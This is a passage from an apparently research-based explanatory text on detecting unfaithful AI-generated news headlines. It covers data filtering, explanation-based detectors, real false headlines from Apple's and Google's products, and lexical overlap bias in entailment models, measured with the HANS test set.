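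Filtering left 71% of the Gigaword training pairs and 49% of the Japanese ones. To replace the removed pairs, Matsumaru and colleagues used self-training, in which they generated new headlines for the discarded leads and added these pairs to the filtered set. They then trained otherwise identical generators on each of the full, filtered and refilled datasets.

One lead reported that suspected Muslim militants had shot five men who had formed a village patrol. The generator trained on all the data wrote "Suspected Militants Kill Five in Kashmir", although the lead named no place and the journalist's headline gave the location as southern Egypt. After filtering and self-training, the generator wrote "Suspected Muslim Militants Kill Five". For a lead about rising share prices in Tokyo, the headline changed from "Tokyo stocks rise, dollar lower against yen" to "Tokyo stocks end higher". The claim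 about the dollar had been a guess based on how stocks and the dollar usually move. In both cases, the new headline left out the invented detail.

### The support score

Matsumaru and colleagues also measured lexical overlap, the share of a headline's words that come from its source, and multiplied it by 100 to get a support score. They first applied it to UniLM, which then had the highest ROUGE scores on Gigaword. Half of its 1,936 headlines scored above 80, and 9% scored below 40. The correlation between the support score and ROUGE-1 was only 0.189, so a headline's similarity to the journalist's is a weak predictor of whether its words come from the lead.

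The researchers called the score a rough estimate of truthfulness, but it is very rough and more useful as a measure of copying. The false Prince George sentence would score 100. "70,000 employees", which the annotators accepted for "69,700 local people to work", would score 0 because the two phrases share no words.

| Training data | ROUGE-1 | Support score | Accepted by classifier | Accepted by judge |
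|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, all pairs | 35.80 | 75.38 | 85.78% | 77.06% |
| Gigaword, filtered | 35.24 | 77.61 | 91.50% | – |
| Gigaword, filtered and refilled | 35.85 | 79.91 | 93.56% | 85.32% |
| Japanese, all pairs | 48.08 | 89.10 | 90.29% | 89.91% |
| Japanese, filtered | 46.08 | 90.14 | 95.67% | – |
| Japanese, filtered and refilled | 45.62 | 90.65 | 96.26% | 92.66% |

ROUGE scores hardly changed on Gigaword and fell by about 2.5 points on JAMUL, the Japanese test set. Matsumaru and colleagues suspected that the filter had left too few Japanese pairs for self-training to work well, or that the discarded headlines had a different style from the rest.

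### How far the gains can be trusted

For the last column of the table, one person judged 109 headlines per dataset from each of two generators. The number judged truthful rose from 84 to 93 on Gigaword and from 98 to 101 on JAMUL.

If the judgments of the two generators were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the gains would both include zero, running from −2 to +19 percentage points for Gigaword and from −5 to +10 for JAMUL.

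A paired test would be fairer, since both generators worked from the same articles. It ignores articles where both headlines got the same verdict and compares how many headlines improved with how many got worse. The paper reports only the totals, which show that nine more Gigaword headlines improved than got worse. This difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if at most four headlines got worse. The two-sided p-value is 0.049 if 13 improved and 4 got worse, but 0.064 if 14 improved and 5 got worse. On JAMUL, even the most favourable case, with three better and none worse, gives a p-value of 0.25.

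The classifier's verdicts don't have this problem, because it scored 10,000 Gigaword headlines. But Matsumaru and colleagues acknowledge that the same classifier had selected the training data. If it wrongly accepts some kind of false headline, that kind stays in the training data and also passes the evaluation when it appears in the output. On Gigaword, the classifier's acceptance rate was eight or nine percentage points higher than the judge's, both before and after filtering. The gap didn't grow, which is mildly reassuring, but with 109 headlines a change of several points could easily go unnoticed.

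Copying may explain some or all of the gain. On Gigaword the support score rose by 4.5 points, and a headline that takes more of its words from the lead has less room for invented details. An entailment classifier that relies on shared words would also keep pairs that copy and discard faithful paraphrases, which would teach the generator to copy more. On JAMUL the support score rose by only 1.6 points and the judge found little improvement, which fits this explanation, though the human sample is too small to be strong evidence. Comparing headlines with equal support scores would show how much of the gain remains when copying is held constant.

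The finding about the training data is thus much firmer than the finding about removing unsupported pairs. Removing them probably does reduce invented content, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

### Detectors that explain their verdicts

A publisher can also check each headline after a program has written it. *Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes ExHalder, a detector built at Google to find generated headlines that their articles don't support. The team collected 6,270 articles with headlines from NHNet, a 2020 headline generator, and had three journalism graduates judge whether each article supported its headline. By majority vote, 1,934 of the headlines (31%) were unsupported. One of them, "Cambridge university to stop online lectures", was generated for an article about the university moving all its lectures online until summer 2021. The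 headline takes most of its words from the article's title but reverses the meaning.

For 2,074 of the examples the graduates had also written a comment. ExHalder uses such comments as explanations, in three components built on T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters:

- The explainer receives an article, a headline and the correct verdict, and writes a reason for the verdict.
- The reasoning classifier receives the article and headline, and outputs a verdict followed by a reason.
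- The hinted classifier receives the article, the headline and a reason, and outputs only a verdict.

The components train first on e-SNLI and ANLI, two NLI datasets with human explanations. The explainer then writes more explanations for these examples, which enlarges the training set for the two classifiers. In the main experiment, training continued on 5,190 of the headline pairs. To check a new headline, the system runs the reasoning classifier, passes the reason it generates to the hinted classifier, and averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

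| Method | Accuracy | Unfaithful headlines caught |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, surface features only | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| BERT | 73.5% | 31.4% |
| T5 | 82.4% | 66.9% |
| ExHalder without NLI training | 82.1% | 66.1% |
| ExHalder without explanations | 83.2% | 64.7% |
| ExHalder | 84.5% | 67.2% |

The published figures imply that about a third of the 731 test headlines were unfaithful, so a detector that accepted every headline would be 67% accurate. XGBoost, a standard classification method, was less accurate than that when it used features such as the number of shared words and the edit distance between texts. Surface similarity is evidently a poor predictor of whether these headlines are faithful.

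By the same arithmetic, ExHalder wrongly rejected about 7% of the faithful headlines. It missed a third of the unfaithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is around 80%. It beat plain T5 by two percentage points, or about 15 headlines. NLI training and explanations helped more together than either did alone.

Shen and colleagues also tested the detector, without any headline training, on six public datasets, four of summaries and two of fact-checking claims. Its average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 77.2% for a T5 model of the same size trained only on ANLI. On the one-sentence BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues, the detector scored 75.4% and the T5 model scored 66.7%.

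The explanations help most when a person reviews the verdict. The graduates had accepted "SpaceX delays launch of Starlink satellites", but ExHalder rejected it because it didn't mention an IPO. The article was about a delay to Starlink's stock market listing, so the detector was right and the human label was wrong. In other cases the explanation shows that the detector wrongly rejected a faithful rewording. It rejected "Lockdown at 16 hotspots in Thane till March 31" for an unsupported date, although the article said "till March end", and it rejected a headline saying that a phone had "launched" because the article said "unveiled".

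An explanation can be fluent but poorly reasoned. An article about the soap opera *Hollyoaks* said that the programme would tackle male suicide through the character Kyle, who had caused a car crash the week before. The explainer was given the verdict that a headline about Kyle taking his own life was false, and it wrote that he was in a car crash and so doesn't take his own life. The crash does not rule out suicide. The explainer always receives a verdict to justify, so it can produce a reason even when the article doesn't contain a good one.

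### Seven kinds of error in five languages

*Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024) extended this work to 11,469 pairs in English, German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, again with headlines from NHNet. Annotators labelled each pair as support, neutral or contradiction, then marked the specific fault. A contradictory headline could present an opinion or rumour as fact, give a wrong number, or conflict with the article in some other way. A neutral one could add information, omit important information, be off topic, or have some other fault.

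The headline "Meghan McCain criticizes vaccine" is an example of added information, because the article reported a backlash to her comments on the vaccine rollout but not whether she was for or against the vaccine. The headline "Auburn loss to Tulane" names the right teams but contradicts its article, which reported that Auburn beat Tulane 24–6.

Two annotators judged each pair and agreed on the main label for 74.3% of them. Two more people reviewed the rest, and only pairs with a majority verdict stayed in the final set. About a third of that set was neutral or contradictory, and about 21% of those headlines had more than one fault.

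The best detector was mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion parameters, trained on NLI data and on the annotators' explanations. Its accuracy on the three main labels was 74.0% when it predicted them directly, and 74.3% when it predicted the specific faults and the researchers converted these back to the main labels.

The smallest model in the comparison, mDeBERTa without NLI training, had an accuracy of 63.70% and a weighted F1 score of 49.57%. A model that always answers "support" would get the same scores on a test set where 63.7% of the headlines are supported. The best detector therefore beat this baseline by fewer than 11 points. NLI training raised mDeBERTa's accuracy to 66.8%, three points above the baseline.

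Among general-purpose language models given a few worked examples instead of training, Google's PaLM 2 reached about 67% and an early 2024 version of GPT-4 reached 66%. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. With examples in English, PaLM 2's largest version was right on 81% of English headlines but only 51% of Spanish and 53% of German ones. Different proportions of supported headlines in each language may explain part of that gap.

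All the headlines came from one generator, so the dataset provides limited evidence about newer generators. The researchers tried to test this by having PaLM 2 and GPT-4 write headlines with the same faults as 25 originals. Accuracy was 64%, but with a sample of about 25, the margin of error is nearly 20 points.

### False headlines in real products

In late 2024 Apple began using AI to condense the notifications that news apps send to iPhones. The BBC News article *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* reported an alert under the BBC's name that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The two other stories in the alert were accurate. A screenshot of an earlier alert, which the BBC could not verify, showed "Netanyahu arrested" under the name of the *New York Times*. The newspaper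 had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) listed two more false alerts with the BBC's logo, one claiming that the darts player Luke Littler had won a world final that had not yet taken place and the other that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

The Netanyahu alert is a clear entailment failure, because a new arrest warrant does not imply that the arrest has happened. A word-matching check might miss the error, since the report would contain both "Netanyahu" and some form of "arrest". The Mangione alert is harder to analyse because, as heise online noted in *False information from Apple Intelligence*, it was not clear what the BBC's original notification said. That notification is the right premise, since it is the text Apple's software was shortening,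 and without it nobody can compute the overlap or say which words the program recombined.

Apple did not respond to the BBC's December complaint until January 2025, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to BBC News in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

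No existing check could meet that standard, but Apple restored the news summaries anyway in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26 (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Apple said that it had improved them. Users could turn them on or off by category, and the summaries appeared in italics with a label. AppleInsider quoted the warning beside the news option: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac, in *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, confirmed that the released version also included the feature. Readers still have to open the article to find out whether a generated headline is wrong.

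Google made similar errors in Discover, the feed of stories on its phones and in its app. In December 2025 it was replacing some publishers' headlines with AI-written ones, in what it called a "small UI experiment" (Android Authority, 2025). The Decoder gave the example of an Ars Technica story whose headline said not to expect console prices for Valve's Steam Machine. Google's version, "Steam Machine price revealed", was false. Another story reported that one AMD graphics card was outselling a whole Nvidia series at a German retailer, and Google shortened this to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". This is closer to the Comcast headline, because the story supports one reading of it, but most readers would take it to mean much more than sales at one shop.

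By January 2026, 9to5Google reported, Google was calling the AI headlines a feature and saying that they performed "well for user satisfaction". The AI had given 9to5Google's own article on wireless charging the headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels", but the article said only that a faster charger doesn't usually make much difference. Google disclosed that AI had generated the text, but readers had to tap "See more" to find the notice.

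*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (CJR, 2026) describes the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Google had attached to a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google defended such lines as titles for "trending topics" rather than headlines for individual articles, but they look like headlines and often link to a single story. The distinction matters for an entailment check only if the topic has several articles, because the premise should then include all of them. If the PCMag article is the only one, the line fails the check whether it is treated as a topic title or a headline.

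Google also tried rewriting headlines in its search results. It replaced The Verge's wry headline about Microsoft's rebranding of Copilot, its AI assistant, with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that a language model had generated the new headline from text on the article's page, and that Google did not plan to launch the feature. The complaint in this case was mainly about who gets to write the headline, which an entailment check can't address.

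These cases are known only because journalists noticed them, so we can't calculate an error rate from them, but there are some figures for related products. In *On-Device Foundational Biases*, AI Forensics gave Apple's summarizer 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, and it invented an association in 15% of them. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model a third of the size, did so in 6%, so small size alone does not explain the errors. Petrova (2026) reported in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that one claim in nine in those summaries lacked support in the cited sources. Neither figure applies directly to news headlines, which are much shorter than search summaries and less ambiguous than the test scenarios.

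Southern (2026), in *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*, reported that Google now tells other publishers to check AI-generated content by hand before publication, including titles, which is stricter than only requiring a label. Checking by hand is hard for a feed that rewrites headlines at scale, so an automatic check would be most useful there.

If unfaithful headlines are rare, many of the headlines an entailment check rejects would be faithful. But Apple and Google already have the publisher's own headline or notification, and could show that whenever a generated one fails the check. False rejections would then do little harm, so they could set a much stricter threshold than a newsroom that has to review every flagged headline.

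## Lexical overlap bias in entailment models

A stricter threshold catches a false headline only if the model gives it a low score. Entailment models often give high scores to false sentences whose words all come from the premise, an error called overlap bias. They also tend to reject true sentences that share few words with the premise, which is called reverse overlap bias.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define lexical overlap as |h ∩ p| / |h|, the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. In one of their examples, the premise "A woman in a blue shirt and green hat looks up at the camera" entails the hypothesis "A woman wearing a blue shirt and green hat looks at the camera". Only "wearing" is new among the 13 words in the hypothesis, so the overlap is 12/13, or 0.92. In another pair, the premise is "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching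 in the air for a basketball", and the hypothesis changes "men" to "women". The overlap is 11/12, also 0.92, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Pairs with the same overlap can therefore have different labels. A pair can even be entailment with no overlap, as with "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside".

Other papers calculate overlap differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, divide the number of distinct shared words by the number of distinct words in the shorter text, which in a headline check is nearly always the headline. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) divides by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. This second measure suits headlines badly, because a headline that took all ten of its words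 from an article with 250 distinct words would score only 0.04.

### Three nested shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, described three simple rules, or heuristics, that a model could follow without working out what the sentences mean:

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
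- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure.

Each rule is right about some sentences and wrong about others.

| Heuristic | Example where it works | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
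| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The rules are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore get all three failing examples wrong.

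Summarization programs make similar errors. The Prince George sentence leaves out part of its source, so it satisfies the lexical overlap heuristic but not the subsequence heuristic. The summary in which a federal judge approves police training materials resembles the example where the constituent heuristic fails, because it states as fact a clause that began with "if".

### Why a model learns the shortcut

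Training adjusts a model to make fewer errors on its training examples. A rule that is usually right reduces those errors even if it is not a valid way to reason. McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and found 2,158 that were entailment and 261 that were not. Always answering "entailment" for these pairs would be right 89% of the time, although only about a third of all MNLI pairs are entailment. The narrower rules are each right about 95% of the time.

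Of the 261 exceptions, 133 are also weak evidence against the rule, because the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, and still follow the overlap rule everywhere else. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one in 3,000 training pairs. In one of these, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In another, the premise mentions a column arguing that liberal education reform has failed, and the hypothesis states the failure as a fact.

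The imbalance probably comes from the way crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis made entirely of premise words has about a 96% chance of being entailed. Deleting words from the premise, an image caption, is a quick way to write a hypothesis that is definitely true. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) suggests that MNLI's workers did the same.

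Changing how the data are collected does not necessarily reduce the bias. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* compared the usual method with two others, one based on sentence similarity and one on translation, and overlap predicted the label much more strongly with both than with the usual method. Filtering the data can help. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, a rule that chose among the three labels by overlap alone was right for 57% of the unfiltered pairs but only 40% of a filtered set of hard pairs. Some correlation between overlap and entailment would probably remain in any natural collection, because copying tends to prevent errors, as the results of Falke and colleagues suggest.

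Overlap bias differs from hypothesis-only artefacts, which are cues in the hypothesis itself, such as the word "nobody" in contradictions. These cues let Gururangan and colleagues predict 67% of SNLI labels without the premise. In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) tested how well the overlapping words alone predict the label by hiding every word that did not occur in both texts. Their model predicted 56% of MNLI labels correctly, compared with 86% for a model given both texts in full.

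### The HANS test set

Ordinary test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a model that relies on the shortcut can still score well on them. McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) in which the shortcut is wrong half the time. For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong answer. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000.

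HANS was also designed to rule out other explanations for a wrong answer. Every noun had to make sense as the subject or object of the verbs, because a model could reject "The book read the student" as implausible. Each verb had to appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant kinds of sentence, so that its grammar would be familiar. A sentence pair testing a broader heuristic could not also fit a narrower one. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the difference between neutral and contradiction was often unclear in these sentences.

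The researchers trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable attention ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives the grammatical structure of each sentence. The fourth model, BERT, was the only one with pretraining.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
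| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The last three columns give accuracy on the pairs where each heuristic gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would score 50%, but nine of these twelve figures are below 10% because the models answered "entailment" almost every time.

BERT's accuracy on lexical overlap was 16% overall but varied widely between templates. It was right 39% of the time when the false hypothesis came from a list, as when "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" was paired with "The presidents saw the tourists". It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, or when it made a passive sentence active but kept the same subject, as when "The senators were helped by the managers" was paired with "The senators helped the managers". A headline that reverses who did what to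 whom contains the same kind of error.

Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. The 95 crowdworkers who passed a set of simple control questions averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% on MNLI for people recruited from the same platform in an earlier study. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). If they had been following the heuristics, they would have made nearly all their errors on the non-entailed pairs, as the models did.

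The BERT figures come from a single training run, and other runs gave quite different results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On subject and object swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, so the earlier 0% was at the bottom of the range. BERT failed on passives much more consistently, with no run scoring above 4%.

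Models trained this way still have the problem. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although the correct share is half. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT correctly classified 9.5% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, give or take 9.8 points between runs. Two copies of a checker could therefore have the same MNLI accuracy but very different error rates on false headlines made of the article's words. A publisher would have to test the copy it plans to use.

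### From no overlap to full overlap

Every hypothesis in HANS has an overlap of 1. To cover the rest of the range, Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then tested them on all of SNLI, divided into seven groups by overlap.

| Overlap | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, non-entailed pairs | RoBERTa, entailed pairs | RoBERTa, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
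| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| 0 | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

At full overlap, BERT labelled nearly every pair as entailed and classified only 13.3% of the non-entailed pairs correctly. Just below full overlap, it classified 83.0% of them correctly. Rajaee and colleagues concluded that the bias towards entailment exists only at full overlap.

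That conclusion may be too generous to the models, because the kind of false sentence also changes just below full overlap. A false hypothesis with full overlap has to rearrange or omit words from the premise. With slightly less overlap, it can contain a new word that conflicts with the premise, like "women" in the basketball example. A model can catch that by comparing "women" with "men", without knowing who did what. If a headline swapped the subject and object and replaced one other word with a synonym, its overlap would be below 1, but a model that ignores word order would probably still accept it. The SNLI groups do not separate these two kinds of false sentence.

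The 13.3% figure is also rough, because by Gururangan and colleagues' count only about 760 of SNLI's non-entailed pairs would have full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that unusual groups like this contain more labeling errors. Their BERT model scored 29.3% and their RoBERTa model 48.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS, where the labels follow from the templates, and both scores are higher than 13.3% but still below chance.

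At low overlap, BERT tends to make the opposite error and miss entailment. When overlap was above 0 but below 0.2, it correctly classified only 55.5% of the entailed pairs, compared with 96.7% of the non-entailed ones. In one entailed pair from this group, the premise has people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis has "Youthful Human beings" gathered around "a flat surface" for a card game. Accuracy on entailed pairs falls with each step down in overlap to this group, then partly recovers for pairs that share no words. Rajaee and colleagues note that reverse overlap bias affects more of the overlap range than overlap bias does.

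It is harder to show that low overlap itself causes these errors. Pairs with low overlap may be more difficult because they require knowledge beyond recognising repeated words, such as knowing that poker is a card game. HANS controls for such differences at full overlap, but Rajaee and colleagues had no similar test set for low overlap and recommended building one. Either way, a publisher's check rejects faithful headlines that are worded differently from the article.

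### When the premise is a whole article

Rajaee and colleagues tested the models on photo captions, so applying their results to news articles is an inference. The articles used to train the FactCC checker average 546 words, according to *Falsesum* (2022), about 25 times the length of a typical MNLI premise. Lengthening a premise adds words that a headline might match, so full overlap becomes more likely. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020), as a group of news articles grew, it contained more of the summary's words, and the largest groups tended to contain them all.

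In the invented article about the Mill Street library, the false headline "Residents voted to close library" has an overlap of 0.8 with the sentence about the council's vote, because only "Residents" is missing. That word appears in a later sentence about the signatures, so the headline's overlap with the whole article is 1. If the SNLI results carry over, comparing the headline with the whole article instead of the one sentence moves it from a group where BERT caught 83.0% of non-entailed pairs to one where it caught 13.3%.

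Full overlap is also much weaker evidence of truth when the text is long. *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice reading test with long articles, found that wrong answers could consist entirely of words from the article. Choosing the option with the most overlap gave 26.6% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that learned from short captions to trust full overlap would therefore be relying on a weak cue when checking claims against long texts.

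Splitting the article into sentences, as SummaC does, lowers the overlap and should reduce this risk, but it could increase false rejections. The faithful headline "Council to close library despite 3,000 signatures" has an overlap of 0.86 with the whole article but at most 0.57 with any one sentence. In the SNLI results, BERT correctly classified 92.9% of entailed pairs in the higher-overlap group and 74.2% in the lower-overlap group.

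Many faithful headlines would not fully overlap with the premise even if it were the whole article. *News Article Teaser Tweets and How to Generate Them* (2018) found that an average of 74% of a headline's words occur in its article. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) reported 64% for the BBC's one-sentence summaries and 83% for CNN's longer ones. A false headline that recombines the article's words could therefore have more overlap than a typical faithful headline, and a biased model would tend to prefer the false one.

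The SNLI results don't show how strongly the bias carries over to articles. The models learned it from premises of one or two sentences, where the matching words are close together, and they may respond less to the same words scattered across a 500-word article.

### Where the bias comes from

The bias could come from pretraining, the fine-tuning data or the network's design. To test pretraining, Rajaee and colleagues examined BERT before it was trained on any NLI examples. Because pretraining teaches BERT to fill in missing words, they put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no". On HANS, BERT was right on 57.5% of the entailed pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailed ones, which is close to balanced. After fine-tuning on only 32 examples of each label, it was right on 98.3% of the entailed pairs and 3.3% of the non-entailed ones.

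The balanced result is weak evidence on its own, because the untrained BERT also got only 42% of MNLI pairs right. A model that is mostly guessing may show no bias because it can't do the task. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) had reported the same kind of test on RoBERTa-large, a more capable model. Before fine-tuning, it scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. Fine-tuning on 512 examples of each label raised its MNLI accuracy to 84.3% but lowered its HANS accuracy to 54.8%, and its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs dropped below 10%.

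The models can hardly have learned the full-overlap rule directly from the examples, because only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have full overlap and a random sample of 96 would contain fewer than one on average. More likely, they learned that entailment becomes more probable as overlap increases, and extended this pattern to cases they had barely seen. Rajaee and colleagues also tried balanced samples, in which each label had the same mix of overlap levels. With 512 examples of each label, BERT still got 86.8% of entailed HANS pairs right and only 15.8% of non-entailed ones. These figures varied by more than ten points between runs, but they suggest that the correlation between overlap and entailment in the training data is not the only cause of the bias.

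Larger models can overcome the bias without changing the data. Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on all of MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one and six passes through the training data.

| Model | Passes | MNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
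| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Bandel and colleagues measure the bias by subtracting the last column from the one before it. On that measure, longer training cut BERT-base's bias from 93.7 points to 18.5. But its accuracy on entailed pairs fell by nearly as much as its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose, so its balanced accuracy increased only from 50.5% to 52.8%. The model answered "entailment" less often but was not much better at telling the pairs apart. RoBERTa-large did learn to tell them apart, with a balanced accuracy of 96.0%.

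These results seem to conflict with those of Utama and colleagues, who found that more data made RoBERTa-large more biased, but the amounts of data were very different. A sample with 512 examples of each label would contain about one pair that contradicts the overlap rule, while the full training set contains 261. A capable model may learn the shortcut from the first few hundred examples and unlearn it after training on enough exceptions.

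Bandel and colleagues suspect that pretraining makes larger models better at learning from rare cases. They tested the pretrained models on 3,000 new sentences, sorted by probability. On probable sentences, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa had 4% and 8% lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the base versions. On improbable sentences, the reductions were 15% and 33%. This fits their explanation, but it does not show that the same ability helps a model learn from the exceptions in MNLI.

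The design of the network matters less, except when it makes the task impossible. Decomposable attention has no access to word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors", however much data it is trained on. SPINN, which receives the sentence structure, did somewhat better than ESIM on the subsequence and constituent pairs with the same training data, but it still got about nine in ten of them wrong. McCoy and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors of ESIM, SPINN and BERT by adding HANS-like pairs to the training data, which shows that those designs can represent the distinction.

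The question remains whether BERT had already learned the necessary grammar in pretraining. Min and colleagues added about 1,200 examples to MNLI in which the subject and object had changed places. BERT also improved on types of sentence that were not added. For instance, its accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". It had apparently learned the grammar in pretraining but had not learned from MNLI to use it when judging entailment. Its accuracy on passives reached only 13%, however, and Min and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned enough about passives in pretraining.

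## How overlap bias distorts faithfulness scores

In a faithfulness check, overlap bias leads to false acceptances, and reverse overlap bias leads to false rejections. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes a summary that a checker with overlap bias could wrongly accept: "The world 's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898". Every word of it comes from the article, but the article gave that date as her birthday and reported that she died a few weeks after turning 117. ExHalder made a false rejection when it ruled against "launched" in place of "unveiled".

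### The Malcolm Fraser example

One sentence in the data of Falke and colleagues concerned a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, and his wife Tamie. It reported that the house had opened for inspection a day after his death. A summarization program produced two shorter versions. The correct one said that the home "was built for former prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife tamie". The incorrect one said that it "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". The five models gave these entailment probabilities:

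| Model | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 34% | 99% |
| Decomposable attention | 86% | 96% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 54% | 99% |
| ESIM | 94% | 96% |
| BERT | 99% | 96% |

With any threshold up to 0.96, all five models would accept the claim that somebody built a house for inspection after Fraser died. Four of them also scored it higher than the correct sentence.

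Overlap bias can explain the high scores but not the order of the two sentences. Both have an overlap of 1, and they copy in similar ways. Each joins three runs of source words, 2, 4 and 8 words long in the correct sentence and 2, 3 and 8 in the incorrect one. A model based only on copying would score them almost equally. InferSent also gives the correct sentence only 34%, a false rejection that low overlap can't have caused. Falke and colleagues' other suggestion, that news text differs too much from the training data, may explain some of this.

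Overlap bias therefore affects thresholds and rankings differently. If all the candidates copy equally, the bias raises all their scores without changing the ranking, but it can push false candidates over a threshold. If some candidates copy more than others, it also changes the ranking. *FEQA* reports that the program whose summaries Falke and colleagues reranked took more than 99% of its words from the article. Differences in overlap with the whole article can hardly explain why reranking failed so often there, although overlap with single sentences may have varied more.

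### Scores at different levels of copying

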